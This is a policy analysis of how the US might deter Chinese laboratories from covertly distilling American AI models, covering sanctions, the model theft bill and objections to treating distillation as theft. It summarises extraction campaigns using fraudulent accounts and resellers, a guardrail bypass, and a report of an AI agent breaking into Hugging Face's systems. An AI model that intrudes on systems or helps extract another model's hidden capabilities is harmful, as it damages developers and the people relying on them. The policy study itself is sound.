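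The last two rows of the table describe a company that better enforcement would not deter, because even if punishment were certain, the company would lose less from it than it gained by copying. A laboratory with no American assets and few Western customers might be in this position, and the government would then need heavier penalties or some way of making copying less rewarding. Existing law is therefore enough only if the punishments it allows would outweigh the gains from copying. Neither Fedasiuk nor IAPS estimates these amounts, but Fedasiuk suggests that the losses could be substantial, because sanctions could cut Chinese laboratories off from American cloud services, American investors and the Western business customers they are courting.

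Sanctions can also reduce the gain from distillation. The Commerce Department already blacklists middlemen who help others evade export controls, and Fedasiuk proposes that it treat distillation resellers the same way. A determined laboratory would find other resellers, but they would probably be slower, more expensive and able to handle less traffic.

A company also has to expect better treatment if it stops. Khawam would therefore increase the pressure in stages, starting with the Entity List. The president would then issue an order under the existing emergency powers act, barring American cloud companies from renting training computers to the listed laboratories and freezing the assets of individual executives and resellers. The government would freeze the laboratories' own assets only if the campaigns continued. At each stage it would state what a company must do to get relief, such as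 dismantling its network of fraudulent accounts. If the government imposed everything at once without such terms, a laboratory would have little left to lose by carrying on. Zhipu AI, now known as Z.AI, has been on the Entity List since January 2025 for helping China's military modernize, yet the September advisory accuses it of distilling American models into mid-2026. Giving up distillation would not by itself have removed the stated reason for its listing.

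Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, published in *Lawfare*, objects that this reasoning ignores what Chinese governments pay companies to do. Beijing's Yizhuang development zone, for example, reimburses 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese AI chips and 30 percent if it does not. American penalties cannot change these subsidies, which reward companies for building capable models by whatever means. But a subsidy that helps honest and dishonest developers equally does not make copying more attractive than lawful research. If penalties push a laboratory from distillation into its own research, they achieve what Fedasiuk wants. Sun accepts that each prosecution changes the calculation for other potential offenders.

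Sun's argument about chips is harder to answer. Sun says that restricting chips makes Chinese companies more dependent on the state and more eager to acquire abilities in every way they can, including distillation. An Entity List penalty might then increase the gain from copying. If it raised G in the example from $50 million to $90 million, a 20 percent chance of punishment would no longer be enough, and the chance would have to be 22.5 percent. IAPS expects the opposite effect, because large-scale distillation itself takes a lot of computing power, so a laboratory short of chips would have trouble using the answers.

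### Delay and the burden on American companies

Advocates of enforcement also argue that the government can act sooner under laws it already has. Khawam points out that new legislation takes time while "the executive branch has tools it can use now". Even after the model theft bill became law, officials would have up to 180 days to identify the attackers and another 30 to report to Congress. By comparison, MiniMax needed less than 24 hours to redirect its traffic to a new Claude model. In a second article in Just Security, Khawam supports the bill but says that the executive branch "need not wait for it".

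Those deadlines add up to months, so the objection that new rules take years may overstate the delay for this bill if Congress passes it promptly. Existing law can also be slow to produce results, as PAIPA was in its first three years.

Another objection to new regulation is that it burdens the companies that the copiers have harmed. Villasenor (2025), a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned a House subcommittee that overly broad AI reporting rules "would open the door to economic espionage". If companies had to describe their training methods to regulators, spies would have another place to look for them. The danger is much smaller if a rule only makes companies check who their customers are, but such checks have a different drawback. Toner told the Senate that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity as well, creating barriers for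 ordinary customers, and that some could make American companies less competitive.

A badly drafted ban on distillation could be worse than no ban. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, fears a law that would stop American developers from using distillation while foreign developers continue unpunished. It still wants legislation, as long as Congress drafts it carefully and also strengthens existing powers.

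These objections weigh against new duties for American companies much more than against new penalties for foreign ones, although blacklisting also burdens American cloud companies. Fedasiuk also faults the developers, calling their APIs "embarrassingly porous" and saying that companies that want the government to treat their models' outputs as strategic assets should guard them as such, by verifying customers and watching for suspicious behaviour. Fedasiuk describes sanctions as "a backstop for fraud, not the first line of defense", but does not propose making these precautions compulsory. The plan therefore depends on companies accepting some lost sales and inconvenience for a security benefit that goes partly to the rest of the country.

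### Why the powers may have gone unused

The government may have had good reasons for not using its powers. One is that they are legally weaker than they look. In a July commentary on the model theft bill, the Center for Data Innovation (2026) judged that existing laws, including the CFAA and the main civil trade secrets statute, are probably not enough against coordinated, state-linked extraction. Khawam leaves criminal charges and PAIPA out of the first round of measures. American prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against someone in China, and PAIPA depends on the unsettled question of whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets.

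The other possible reason is diplomatic. According to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2026), an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but officials held the decision back to avoid tension with Beijing. China can retaliate, and Khawam considers restrictions on critical minerals its most consequential option because the United States has little domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

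Legal doubts affect some of the powers more than others. Officials can put a company on the Entity List without proving that it stole a trade secret or broke into a computer, and Khawam believes that the published evidence already meets the "reasonable cause" standard. A new statute would not remove the diplomatic problem either. China would presumably resent sanctions under the model theft bill as much as sanctions under the emergency powers act, and the bill would leave the president free not to impose them. Khawam approves of that freedom because it gives the president something to bargain with.

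However, a threat deters companies only while they believe it. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models through what he called theft. If no penalty follows, laboratories will think one less likely in future. Khawam writes that neither old nor new powers will deter distillation "until deployed or credibly threatened".

A dispute in November showed how a penalty can be delayed inside the government even when the law already allows it. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Bessent was asked about a delayed Entity List decision on Megaspeed, a company involved in a separate case over Nvidia chips. He replied that "Commerce has the pen" and told reporters to ask that department about its internal processes. The episode supports the claim that missing statutes are not always the obstacle. But relying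 on existing powers alone would leave the timing to the same officials who have put off using them. The model theft bill would at least put pressure on them to decide, because it would require a vote and a public list.

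## The case for new laws and stronger measures

People who want new laws accept much of the case for enforcement, and several would begin with the Entity List additions that Fedasiuk also favours. But they doubt that enforcement would be enough. They argue that existing statutes are poorly suited to copying through a public interface, and that the damage gets harder to undo with each generation of American models that Chinese developers distill.

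### The argument from urgency

*Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes this argument at the greatest length. It holds that gains from distillation accumulate. A Chinese developer first fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's answers. The improved model can then solve more problems in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder examples. The developer can add the results to the training data for its next model, which starts from a higher level. Other Chinese developers can then distill the finished model freely. Answers collected from Claude this year could still be improving Chinese models several generations later, which is why CNAS writes that distillers "lock in gains".

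The second part of the argument is that an advantage gained by copying could grow over time. AI systems have begun to do some of the work of AI research, and CNAS expects this to speed up the development of later models. A laboratory that enters this period with a better model would do its research faster. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

IAPS cites a British government assessment that the capabilities of frontier models now double every four months, instead of every eight as before, and that the leading Chinese open-weight models are about eight months behind. An eight-month lag therefore now amounts to two doublings instead of one. Delay in Washington also becomes more harmful, because a seven-month wait now covers nearly two doublings instead of less than one.

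CNAS worries most about what the Chinese state will do with better models. It cites reporting that Unit 61716 of the People's Liberation Army, which handles psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system powered by DeepSeek. It also warns that stronger models would help Chinese hacking groups that have already broken into American infrastructure and telephone networks. The Unit 61716 example shows that the Chinese military uses Chinese models, but not how much distillation has improved those models.

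The CNAS paper overstates one of its comparisons. It cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February amounted to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1. The paper concludes that even a third of the extracted tokens would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude". But a third would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as many. The three companies also took unequal shares. If the exchanges were similar in length, DeepSeek's share of less than 1 percent would be 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, which is smaller than the R1 dataset. The comparison is much stronger for MiniMax, which took most of the total.

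CNAS concedes that outsiders cannot measure the effect of distillation directly, because they lack the distilled data and would have to train the same model twice, with and without it, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues that policymakers should act anyway, because companies in such a competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" by distilling if it did not benefit them. The companies' decision to distill is good evidence that they expected a benefit, but weaker evidence of a large one, since collecting a model's answers costs little compared with training a frontier model.

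Some supporters of new law are more concerned with chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the model theft bill in June, describes distillation as a loophole in export controls because Chinese developers can distill an American model instead of training their own. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) treats distillation as part of a coordinated campaign that also includes direct theft and sabotage, and wants the government to "go on offense".

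### Gaps in existing law

Congress designed export controls mainly for goods, software and technical information that leave the country, but a distiller sends a question to a computer in the United States and gets text back. According to CNAS, BIS does not currently count cloud computing or answers from an API as items subject to its controls. If the Commerce Department put Moonshot on the Entity List, American companies would need a licence to send it controlled chips, but they might still be free to answer its prompts, though the listing would make them more cautious about doing so.

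*Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, identifies gaps of this kind throughout the AI supply chain. OpenAI had written to the committee in February, and the report was published on 16 April. It separates what Chinese companies can lawfully buy, such as many chipmaking tools, from what they "must steal". The committee puts distillation in the second group but uses "steal" in a broad strategic sense. It admits that some of the conduct "exploits newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly".

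The committee's most useful evidence concerns resellers. One, Chatfire, supplies more than 70 smaller operators and processes over $1 million of API usage a day. Another, CloseAI, advertises distillation as a use for its service and appeals to customers that American platforms have repeatedly banned. CNAS found that CloseAI lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. When a reseller budgets for lost accounts, more bans raise its prices but are unlikely to shut it down.

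Many resellers build on two free programs, One API and New API, which developers have copied and modified about 11,000 times. These shared tools may explain why DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax appeared to use similar methods, which CNAS suggests may be a sign that they coordinated their campaigns. Customers of the same market who use the same software would run similar campaigns even without coordinating.

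The House Select Committee on the CCP also found that the resellers' traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom. Chinese law requires both companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, so the committee concludes that "every prompt, output, and usage pattern" is accessible to bodies answerable to the state. It does not document anyone reading the traffic. Internet connections usually encrypt such messages, which would keep a carrier from reading them, but a reseller that decrypts and forwards them could read them.

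The committee asks Congress to treat covert distillation as industrial espionage. It wants the State Department to assess the threat and refer cases to prosecutors, and BIS to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Both steps rely on existing statutes. Its request to define covert distillation in law as a "controlled technology transfer" is newer, and would extend export controls to the extraction of a model's answers. The committee would also require licences for cloud access to controlled AI chips, because a Chinese company can train on American chips in Malaysia without importing any.

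It also recommends raising civil and criminal penalties for export violations and requiring chief executives to certify personally that high-risk licence applications are accurate. The main evidence for these proposals comes from hardware and design software. Cadence Design Systems, for example, agreed to pay more than $140 million after unlawfully exporting chip design tools to a Chinese military university. Larger fines could well change how an American exporter behaves, but they would matter less to a laboratory in Beijing that exports nothing from the United States.

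### What the model theft bill would do

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the model theft bill on 15 April. He told a local radio station that distillation had become "the new frontier of Chinese economic coercion", according to WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee moved the State Department's duties under the bill to the Commerce Department and approved it by 43 votes to 0. In June, Huizenga again filed a text with those changes, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

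The bill defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also get around access controls, rely on fraudulent or unauthorized credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit training on the model's output. The House Select Committee's proposed definition is almost identical.

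The bill's definition depends on querying, so it appears to leave out a hacker who copies the weights directly. The bill adds nothing against this clearest form of model theft, even though its stated purpose in the title is to deter model theft. It also covers only foreign attackers and American-owned models, so it would not apply if one American company distilled another's model.

The penalties apply to "entities of concern", a term that covers companies that are based in China or Russia, have a parent company there, or act under the control of such a company. The Commerce Department could add other countries from a list in its export regulations. Any other foreign company also becomes an entity of concern if it conducts an extraction attack. A French or Canadian startup that broke OpenAI's terms in this way would qualify, even though the sponsors present the bill as a response to adversaries.

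The bill has a separate category for resellers, "fraudulent account network providers," which it defines as foreign entities that knowingly supply accounts to entities of concern that a model's owner excludes because of their location. Services that do no more than hide a user's location for the sake of free expression are exempt. CNAS found that transfer stations are concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. The bill counts Hong Kong as part of China, but its sanctions might not reach an independent reseller in Singapore that only sold accounts, because that reseller might not be an entity of concern.

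The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to determine which entities of concern had conducted attacks or supplied accounts, which governments had helped them, and what harm had resulted. Within 210 days of enactment, it would have to report to Congress and publish advice on detecting and preventing attacks. It would update the report every year for three years and set up a confidential channel for companies to report attacks voluntarily.

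The bill has three main consequences for those whom the assessment identifies.

| Consequence | Who decides | Does it cover attacks before the assessment? | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public list of attackers | Commerce Department | Only those from the past year | Yes |
| Entity List | A committee of several agencies | No | The vote is, but a listing is not |
| Blocking of property | The president | Yes | No |

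The second row matters for the companies that Anthropic and the security agencies have accused, because the required vote covers only attacks that take place after the department completes its assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote due on day 210 would cover a single month of conduct, and the bill sets no date for later votes. The agencies could still list DeepSeek or Alibaba for earlier campaigns under their existing powers, but the bill would not require them to vote on it. This cutoff could be deliberate, since it gives a company a reason to stop before the assessment ends.

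The public list also has a time limit. Suppose the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the department finished its assessment at the end of June. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's affiliates and dated to April through June 2026 would by then be more than a year old, so Alibaba would stay off the list unless the department found something more recent.

For property sanctions, the bill relies on the president's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Many sanctions laws waive that act's requirement to declare a national emergency first, but this bill does not, so it seems to add little to the president's existing authority. The bill exempts food, medicine, humanitarian aid, authorized US intelligence and law enforcement work, and visas that the United States must grant under its agreement with the United Nations. It does not count training as an attack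 if the training complies with the provider's terms or has the provider's permission. It has no separate exemption for academic research or security testing.

The bill's effects would be modest, judging by the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The office expected the work to require the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million through 2031. It predicted that "very few additional people and entities" would face penalties and that American companies would lose little income. These estimates address some of the concern about domestic burdens. But five employees is a small staff for tracing disguised accounts across several providers, and with so few penalties, the bill would have to deter other companies through a handful of cases.

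### Proposed changes to the bill

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to pass the bill after narrowing it. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado's July commentary for the Center, objects mainly to the role of providers' terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies, change often, and prohibit some conduct that threatens nobody's security. If breaking them is enough to trigger federal sanctions, a company can widen their reach by editing its terms. Maldonado would instead require deliberate account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. This definition would still cover everything Anthropic described in February.

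Maldonado is also concerned that a company wrongly named on the public list would have trouble defending itself, because the government would probably rely on disclosures from AI companies and might keep its own intelligence secret. Maldonado proposes that the government publish a summary of the evidence for each listing, written to protect classified sources. The September advisory shows why this would help, since outsiders cannot see the records behind it.

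Maldonado also wants the bill to explicitly protect open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing. The bill currently covers only closed models, but Maldonado expects political pressure to broaden it. The last proposed change concerns the US government's own AI work. The Defense Department wants AI models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military work, and commercial models refuse many military requests, so officials have a reason to train models that lack those refusals. Maldonado considers training on lawfully purchased models entirely different from covert distillation, and asks Congress to make that distinction explicit and the executive branch to explain publicly how its own AI work meets the bill's standards.

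Most of the amendments IAPS proposes would strengthen the bill, and two of them concern information sharing. Antitrust and privacy law may discourage companies from comparing evidence, so IAPS wants the Commerce Department to investigate these barriers and recommend solutions. IAPS also wants the government to be able to share companies' reports confidentially among agencies, because the officials who prepare sanctions may work outside the Commerce Department.

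The first of these problems matters, according to CNAS, because a distiller can divide its requests among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so each company sees only part of the campaign. Amazon also promises cloud customers that it will not share their prompts and answers with the developers of the models they use, so Anthropic may see little of how people use Claude through Amazon. CNAS suggests that companies share hashes, which are short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Matching hashes at two companies would point to a common campaign without revealing the text. CNAS thinks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could settle the legal questions by issuing guidance, without waiting for a statute.

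Another IAPS amendment would stop federal agencies from using AI models made by entities of concern, with exemptions for national security and research. IAPS reasons that the bill would otherwise punish distillers while still letting the government use their products. But because every company based in China is an entity of concern, the ban would also cover Chinese models made without distillation. A separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar agencies from using Chinese open-weight models, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

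The most consequential IAPS proposal would deem extraction attackers to have engaged in activity connected to significant trade secret theft. This would help the government use PAIPA without first showing that a model's answers reveal secrets. But under the bill's current definition of extraction attacks, the government could then treat a breach of contract alone as connected to theft. Congress could reduce this problem by adopting Maldonado's narrower definition along with the IAPS amendment.

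IAPS would also have the Commerce Department update its report at least once a year for five years, instead of once a year for three, because models develop quickly. The assessment would have to examine how to prevent and respond to attacks as well as how to detect them, since the bill already requires the department to publish advice on all three.

### Duties for American companies

Penalties for foreign copiers let American companies decide how carefully to guard their models. Some proposals would limit that choice, and most of them address dangers other than distillation.

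Identity checks are the most direct measure against disguised accounts, but the model theft bill does not require them. CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact for testing AI models, to write guidance on verifying business customers, which would be voluntary for American companies. For foreign firms that route customers' requests to many different models, CNAS proposes a stricter rule. Such a firm would go on the Entity List if distillers had used it and its identity checks were inadequate. The House Select Committee wants to require licences for cloud access to controlled chips. This would come closer to a compulsory identity check in the United States, because a cloud company would have to know who its customer is to apply for a licence. But the licences would apply to companies that rent out chips, and a distiller needs only a model's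 answers.

Several bills would make developers report security incidents. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, counts unauthorized access to or removal of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. Developers would have to report such incidents within 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, describes a similar duty to tell the Secretary of Commerce about security breaches and dangerous capabilities. Under either rule, developers could no longer keep quiet about stolen weights. The FRONTIER Act's provision on weights would not require anyone to report a distillation campaign like those Anthropic found, because covert distillation doesn't take weights.

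Proposals for security standards are older. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, recommended five security levels for model weights. The lowest is meant to withstand amateurs, and the highest the most capable states when they make a theft a top priority. Companies took up these recommendations. Google DeepMind, for example, used the levels in 2025 to describe how well it should protect models with particular dangerous abilities.

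Governments have since begun to write weight security into their rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies' comparison of state and international approaches, found that nearly all call for measures such as protecting weights against unauthorized access. In Congress, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, also by Obernolte and Trahan, would require large developers to address the security of unpublished weights in their safety plans, with fines of up to $1 million a day, Roll Call reported. The draft would also have the Government Accountability Office audit the measures that protect weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A Senate bill, the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, takes a lighter approach and would have the NSA write a guide to protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage (ExecutiveGov, *Bipartisan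 Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*).

The case for compulsory standards is stronger for weight theft than for distillation. Stolen weights can also harm people outside the company, because a thief can remove the model's safeguards, so the developer's own losses may not give it enough reason to pay for protection. Yet standards alone may not stop a determined foreign intelligence service. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies should devote more resources to protecting AI companies from espionage (Defense One, 2026). The government would then bear some of the cost.

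The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 18 September, differs from these proposals because it would regulate what American companies may release. Its reported terms contain no measure against copying. Mills reports that developers would have to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release, and the agency would test whether the models could help users carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill conflicts with an executive order of June 2026 that rules out compulsory licensing of new models.

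### Whether haste favours new laws

If every model generation matters, the government should prefer measures it can use before the next one. The model theft bill does poorly by that standard. By early December, it had not become law more than 220 days after the committee approved it, which is longer than the 210 days the Commerce Department would have to finish the bill's first round of work. The LessWrong post praised Congress for unusual speed when Obernolte and Trahan took seven weeks to turn part of their discussion draft into a bill, but introducing a bill is only the first formal step.

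The executive branch can be much faster. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees in the United States. Mills reports that officials acted after learning of a way around the models' safety guardrails, and that they lifted the restriction on 30 June. The restriction lasted 18 days and required no new statute. Anthropic shut off both models worldwide because it could not quickly exclude only foreign users, so it evidently thought the order covered online use. That seems to conflict with the view that export controls do not cover a model's answers. However, the department was restricting an American company, and it has not shown that it can act as quickly against a foreign copier.

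To address the problem of speed, CNAS proposes using existing law while Congress passes new laws. The president would declare a national emergency over covert distillation and issue an order under the existing emergency powers act, barring American companies from providing AI services to named foreign developers. Full sanctions would apply first to resellers, then to the Chinese laboratories if they continued. Congress would meanwhile pass the model theft bill and the Remote Access Security Act to give these measures a "durable" basis.

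Giving this answer means conceding that the urgent part of the programme needs no new law. The case for legislation then depends on the need to make the measures last and to close the remaining gaps. A president can revoke an emergency order or give it up in a trade negotiation, and IAPS expected export controls to be on the agenda when Trump visited China in May. A statute is harder to bargain away, but this is true only of its compulsory parts. In the model theft bill, those are mainly the assessment, the reports, the public list and the vote.

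The Remote Access Security Act would fill a more definite gap. An emergency order binds American companies and people on American territory, but CNAS says the act would let BIS control remote access to American chips wherever they are, including in a foreign company's data center in Malaysia. The paper is less clear about whether the act is also needed to stop American companies from answering distillers' prompts. It first says an emergency order would provide "immediate and independent authority" to forbid this, but later says neither the order nor the Entity List could fully prevent it without the act. If the first statement is right, the president could close the gap that matters most for distillation without waiting for Congress.

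## The case against treating distillation as theft

IAPS wants Congress to treat anyone who extracts a model's abilities as connected to trade secret theft. In a July 2026 Lawfare essay, Sokhansanj argues that this rests on a mistake, because a distiller never obtains the model and the answers it collects are not the developer's property. Sokhansanj sees the real wrong as the fraud that some distillers commit to get access.

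The distinction affects whom the government would pursue. Suppose a Canadian start-up opens an account with Anthropic under its own name, buys a million answers and trains a competing model on them. A laboratory in Beijing does the same through 2,000 accounts with invented owners. Sokhansanj would leave Anthropic to enforce its contract against the start-up and have the government pursue the laboratory for deception. The model theft bill with the IAPS amendment would let the government treat both as connected to theft.

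### What the distiller takes

A distiller does not obtain the model's weights, so Sokhansanj asks whether it takes some other kind of property. He dismisses copyright because distillation copies none of the model's code and an AI system cannot be the author of its answers. Frontier developers have not alleged that distillers infringe their patents. Trade secret law looks more promising, but it protects only what the owner keeps secret, and anyone with an account can get a model's answers. Distillers do often break their contract with the developer, but Sokhansanj objects that if every such breach counts as theft, "the concept has no limiting principle", and a customer who shared a password against the rules would also be a thief.

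A better argument for calling distillation theft, close to Fedasiuk's, is that distillers using thousands of accounts can learn more than an ordinary customer could. Some also write prompts to draw out things the provider hides. Sokhansanj answers that distillers still receive the kind of output a legitimate user could get. He concedes that the case would be different if they could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning or its token probabilities, but he sees "no evidence that's happening".

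Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the research institute Ai2 and also opposes broad restrictions, writes in *How distillation is used today* that he believes distillers extract a model's reasoning by skirting the API's intended behaviour, because answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. He does not document a particular case, and Google says it protected Gemini's reasoning in the campaign it caught. But if Lambert is right, some distillers are taking information that the developer keeps secret, and Sokhansanj's own test would count against them. Toner adds that a distiller who recreated a competitor's training data might be acquiring trade secrets by improper means, though neither point makes a model's ordinary answers secret.

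### What Sokhansanj would allow and refuse

Sokhansanj wants officials to decide what they are trying to prevent before they choose a remedy. If foreign competitors are using false names to get access to models, the government should help companies make that access more secure. If officials worry that dangerous abilities will spread, they should first find out whether distillation spreads them.

| Measure | Position | Reason |
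|---|---|---|
| Detecting and blocking distillers' accounts | For | This is the most basic defence |
| Sharing threat information among companies and with the government | For | It helps them find fraudulent accounts |
| Lawsuits and prosecutions over false accounts | For, if the facts support them | Evading a ban is worse than breaking a contract |
| Sanctions under the model theft bill | Possibly | They may punish distillers without stopping distillation, and could conflict with trade policy |
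| Defining distillation as trade secret theft | Against | The definition could spread to private lawsuits |
| Property rights in a model's answers | Against | Developers would control text they did not write |

Sokhansanj suggests settling the antitrust doubts about sharing information through either a dedicated statute or guidance based on an existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. Congress had extended that exemption only until 30 September 2026.

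Sokhansanj objects to the trade secret definition because a law aimed at China could end up governing Americans. If Congress defined distillation as trade secret theft so that the president could sanction Moonshot, an American developer might cite the definition when suing an American start-up. Congress would then have come close to creating a property right in AI answers without debating it. Congress could reduce this danger by stating that the definition applies only to sanctions, but Sokhansanj also worries about later bills, which the wording of this one cannot bind.

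A bill from October 2026 comes close to the light approach Sokhansanj prefers. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that the bill would have NIST develop guidance and bring companies together on cyber defence. One of its sponsors told Johnson that distillation attacks encourage stealing over innovation, so a politician can support Sokhansanj's remedies while rejecting his view of theft.

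Sokhansanj would accept stronger measures if distillation proved to be a real safety risk. He suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation study whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities, whether a student model keeps its teacher's safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models already provide as much help. Until then he recommends restraint. This places the burden of proof on those who want to act, who may never be able to meet it given the cost of the direct test that CNAS described.

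His own grounds for doubt are also weak. He points out that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models even though it accounted for a small share of the exchanges Anthropic reported. But Anthropic could count only the traffic to Claude, and the September advisory names other companies' models as well.

### How common distillation is

The best-known evidence that American companies distill one another's models is Elon Musk's testimony at the OpenAI trial on 30 April 2026. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him whether xAI had ever distilled technology from OpenAI. "Generally AI companies distill other AI companies," Musk replied. When Savitt asked whether that was a yes, Musk said "Partly". Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called this perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial to that point. Musk also testified that it was "standard practice to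 use other AIs to validate your AI", according to *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, a Reuters story carried by Emirates 24/7.

Musk is believable about xAI because the admission was awkward for his own company. He is less reliable about other companies because he had an obvious reason to present xAI's conduct as normal. "Validate" is also vague, since a developer can check its model's answers against another model's without training on them.

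Lambert gives firmer examples in *The distillation panic*, a May 2026 essay in Interconnects. The Olmo models he helped build at Ai2 learned from both open and closed models. Nvidia publishes the data it uses in the later stages of training its Nemotron models, and much of it comes from Chinese open-weight models. Lambert thinks it very likely that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. Because Nvidia could download the Chinese models, the Nemotron example shows that distillation is common, but not that developers commonly break a closed provider's terms.

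According to Lambert, the providers have mostly not enforced those terms. Before the recent Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent instance of a provider restricting a company's accounts. He therefore describes distillation from closed models as a grey area, and wants people to call the Chinese campaigns "jailbreaking or abuse". He fears that if officials say "distillation attack" instead, they will come to associate a standard research technique with crime.

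Lambert, who does not defend the accused laboratories, writes that nobody should be able to get information out of a model if its developer did not mean to reveal it. He considers stopping such abuse important to preserving America's lead.

### Costs for American researchers and developers

In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, a June 2026 commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado warns that a badly designed law could criminalize ordinary academic benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. To run one, a researcher uses a script to send a model hundreds or thousands of prompts and save every answer. To the provider, this can look much like collecting training data.

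The model theft bill would not cover benchmarking by Americans, or by anyone who did not use the answers to develop another model. But researchers often test models to improve their own. A foreign group that ran a benchmark on Claude and then trained on some of the answers could not be sure whether the bill applied to it. Toner notes that academics commonly distill the major companies' models, and that people largely consider this legitimate as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor. A broad statute could make this informally accepted practice legally risky.

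Start-ups may find it hard to tell what counts as distillation. Lambert describes a developer who uses GPT to produce a first batch of examples and trains a small model on them to turn PDF files into clean text. The small model then converts a vast number of documents, and the developer trains a new model from scratch on the results. "Is this final model distilled from GPT?" Lambert asks. GPT wrote none of the documents, but it helped to "develop" the final model, and the bill's definition includes that word. A start-up might have several such steps in its history, some inherited from public datasets whose makers did not record which model wrote what.

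Lambert worries most about open-weight models. He expects rules that expose American users of Chinese models to legal risk, or paperwork that small open-source contributors cannot manage, rather than an outright ban by Congress. He thinks that if nearly all Chinese open-weight models became unusable in the United States, American developers would need more than six months to build replacements that people adopted. By then, he thinks, many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects.

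An incident at Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open models, illustrates the dependence. After an AI agent broke into its systems in mid-2026, its security team tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, one of the six companies in the September advisory, and ran it on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 logs. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, recounts the episode in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* to show that American companies now rely on Chinese models even to defend themselves. That reliance has its own dangers, and the Manhattan Institute's October 2026 policy brief, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to hijack or push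 past their safety rules.

Lambert expects Chinese companies to keep distilling American models even if the United States bans it, because Chinese developers of image and video models already use copyrighted material in ways no American company would risk. Fedasiuk thinks nobody could enforce a general ban, since even a legitimate customer can rearrange a model's answers into training data. Fedasiuk also thinks such a ban would protect two or three frontier companies at the expense of every other developer.

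According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, this imbalance already exists without any new law. Its example is Inkling, a model whose American developer could lawfully learn from Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of GPT and Claude. If Moonshot learned from Claude, American developers can get some of Claude's abilities from Kimi but are barred from getting them directly from Claude.

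Thompson would have Congress remove the obstacle by declaring that collecting data to train models is fair use, meaning that copyright law permits it without the owner's consent, and by forbidding terms of service that ban distillation, at least for American customers. Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, also wants American developers to be free to distill. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) quotes his answer to what regulators should do about Chinese distillation, "I would do nothing". Tan wants Americans to be able to pay for answers openly and train on them, rather than use stolen credentials.

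These proposals would help American start-ups, but they would also help Chinese laboratories, a problem that neither man solves in these remarks. An American developer that distilled Claude and published the weights would give the result to everyone, including laboratories in China. Anthropic could no longer refuse, and Chinese developers would need fewer disguised accounts. Thompson himself says that distillation gives Chinese laboratories a big advantage.

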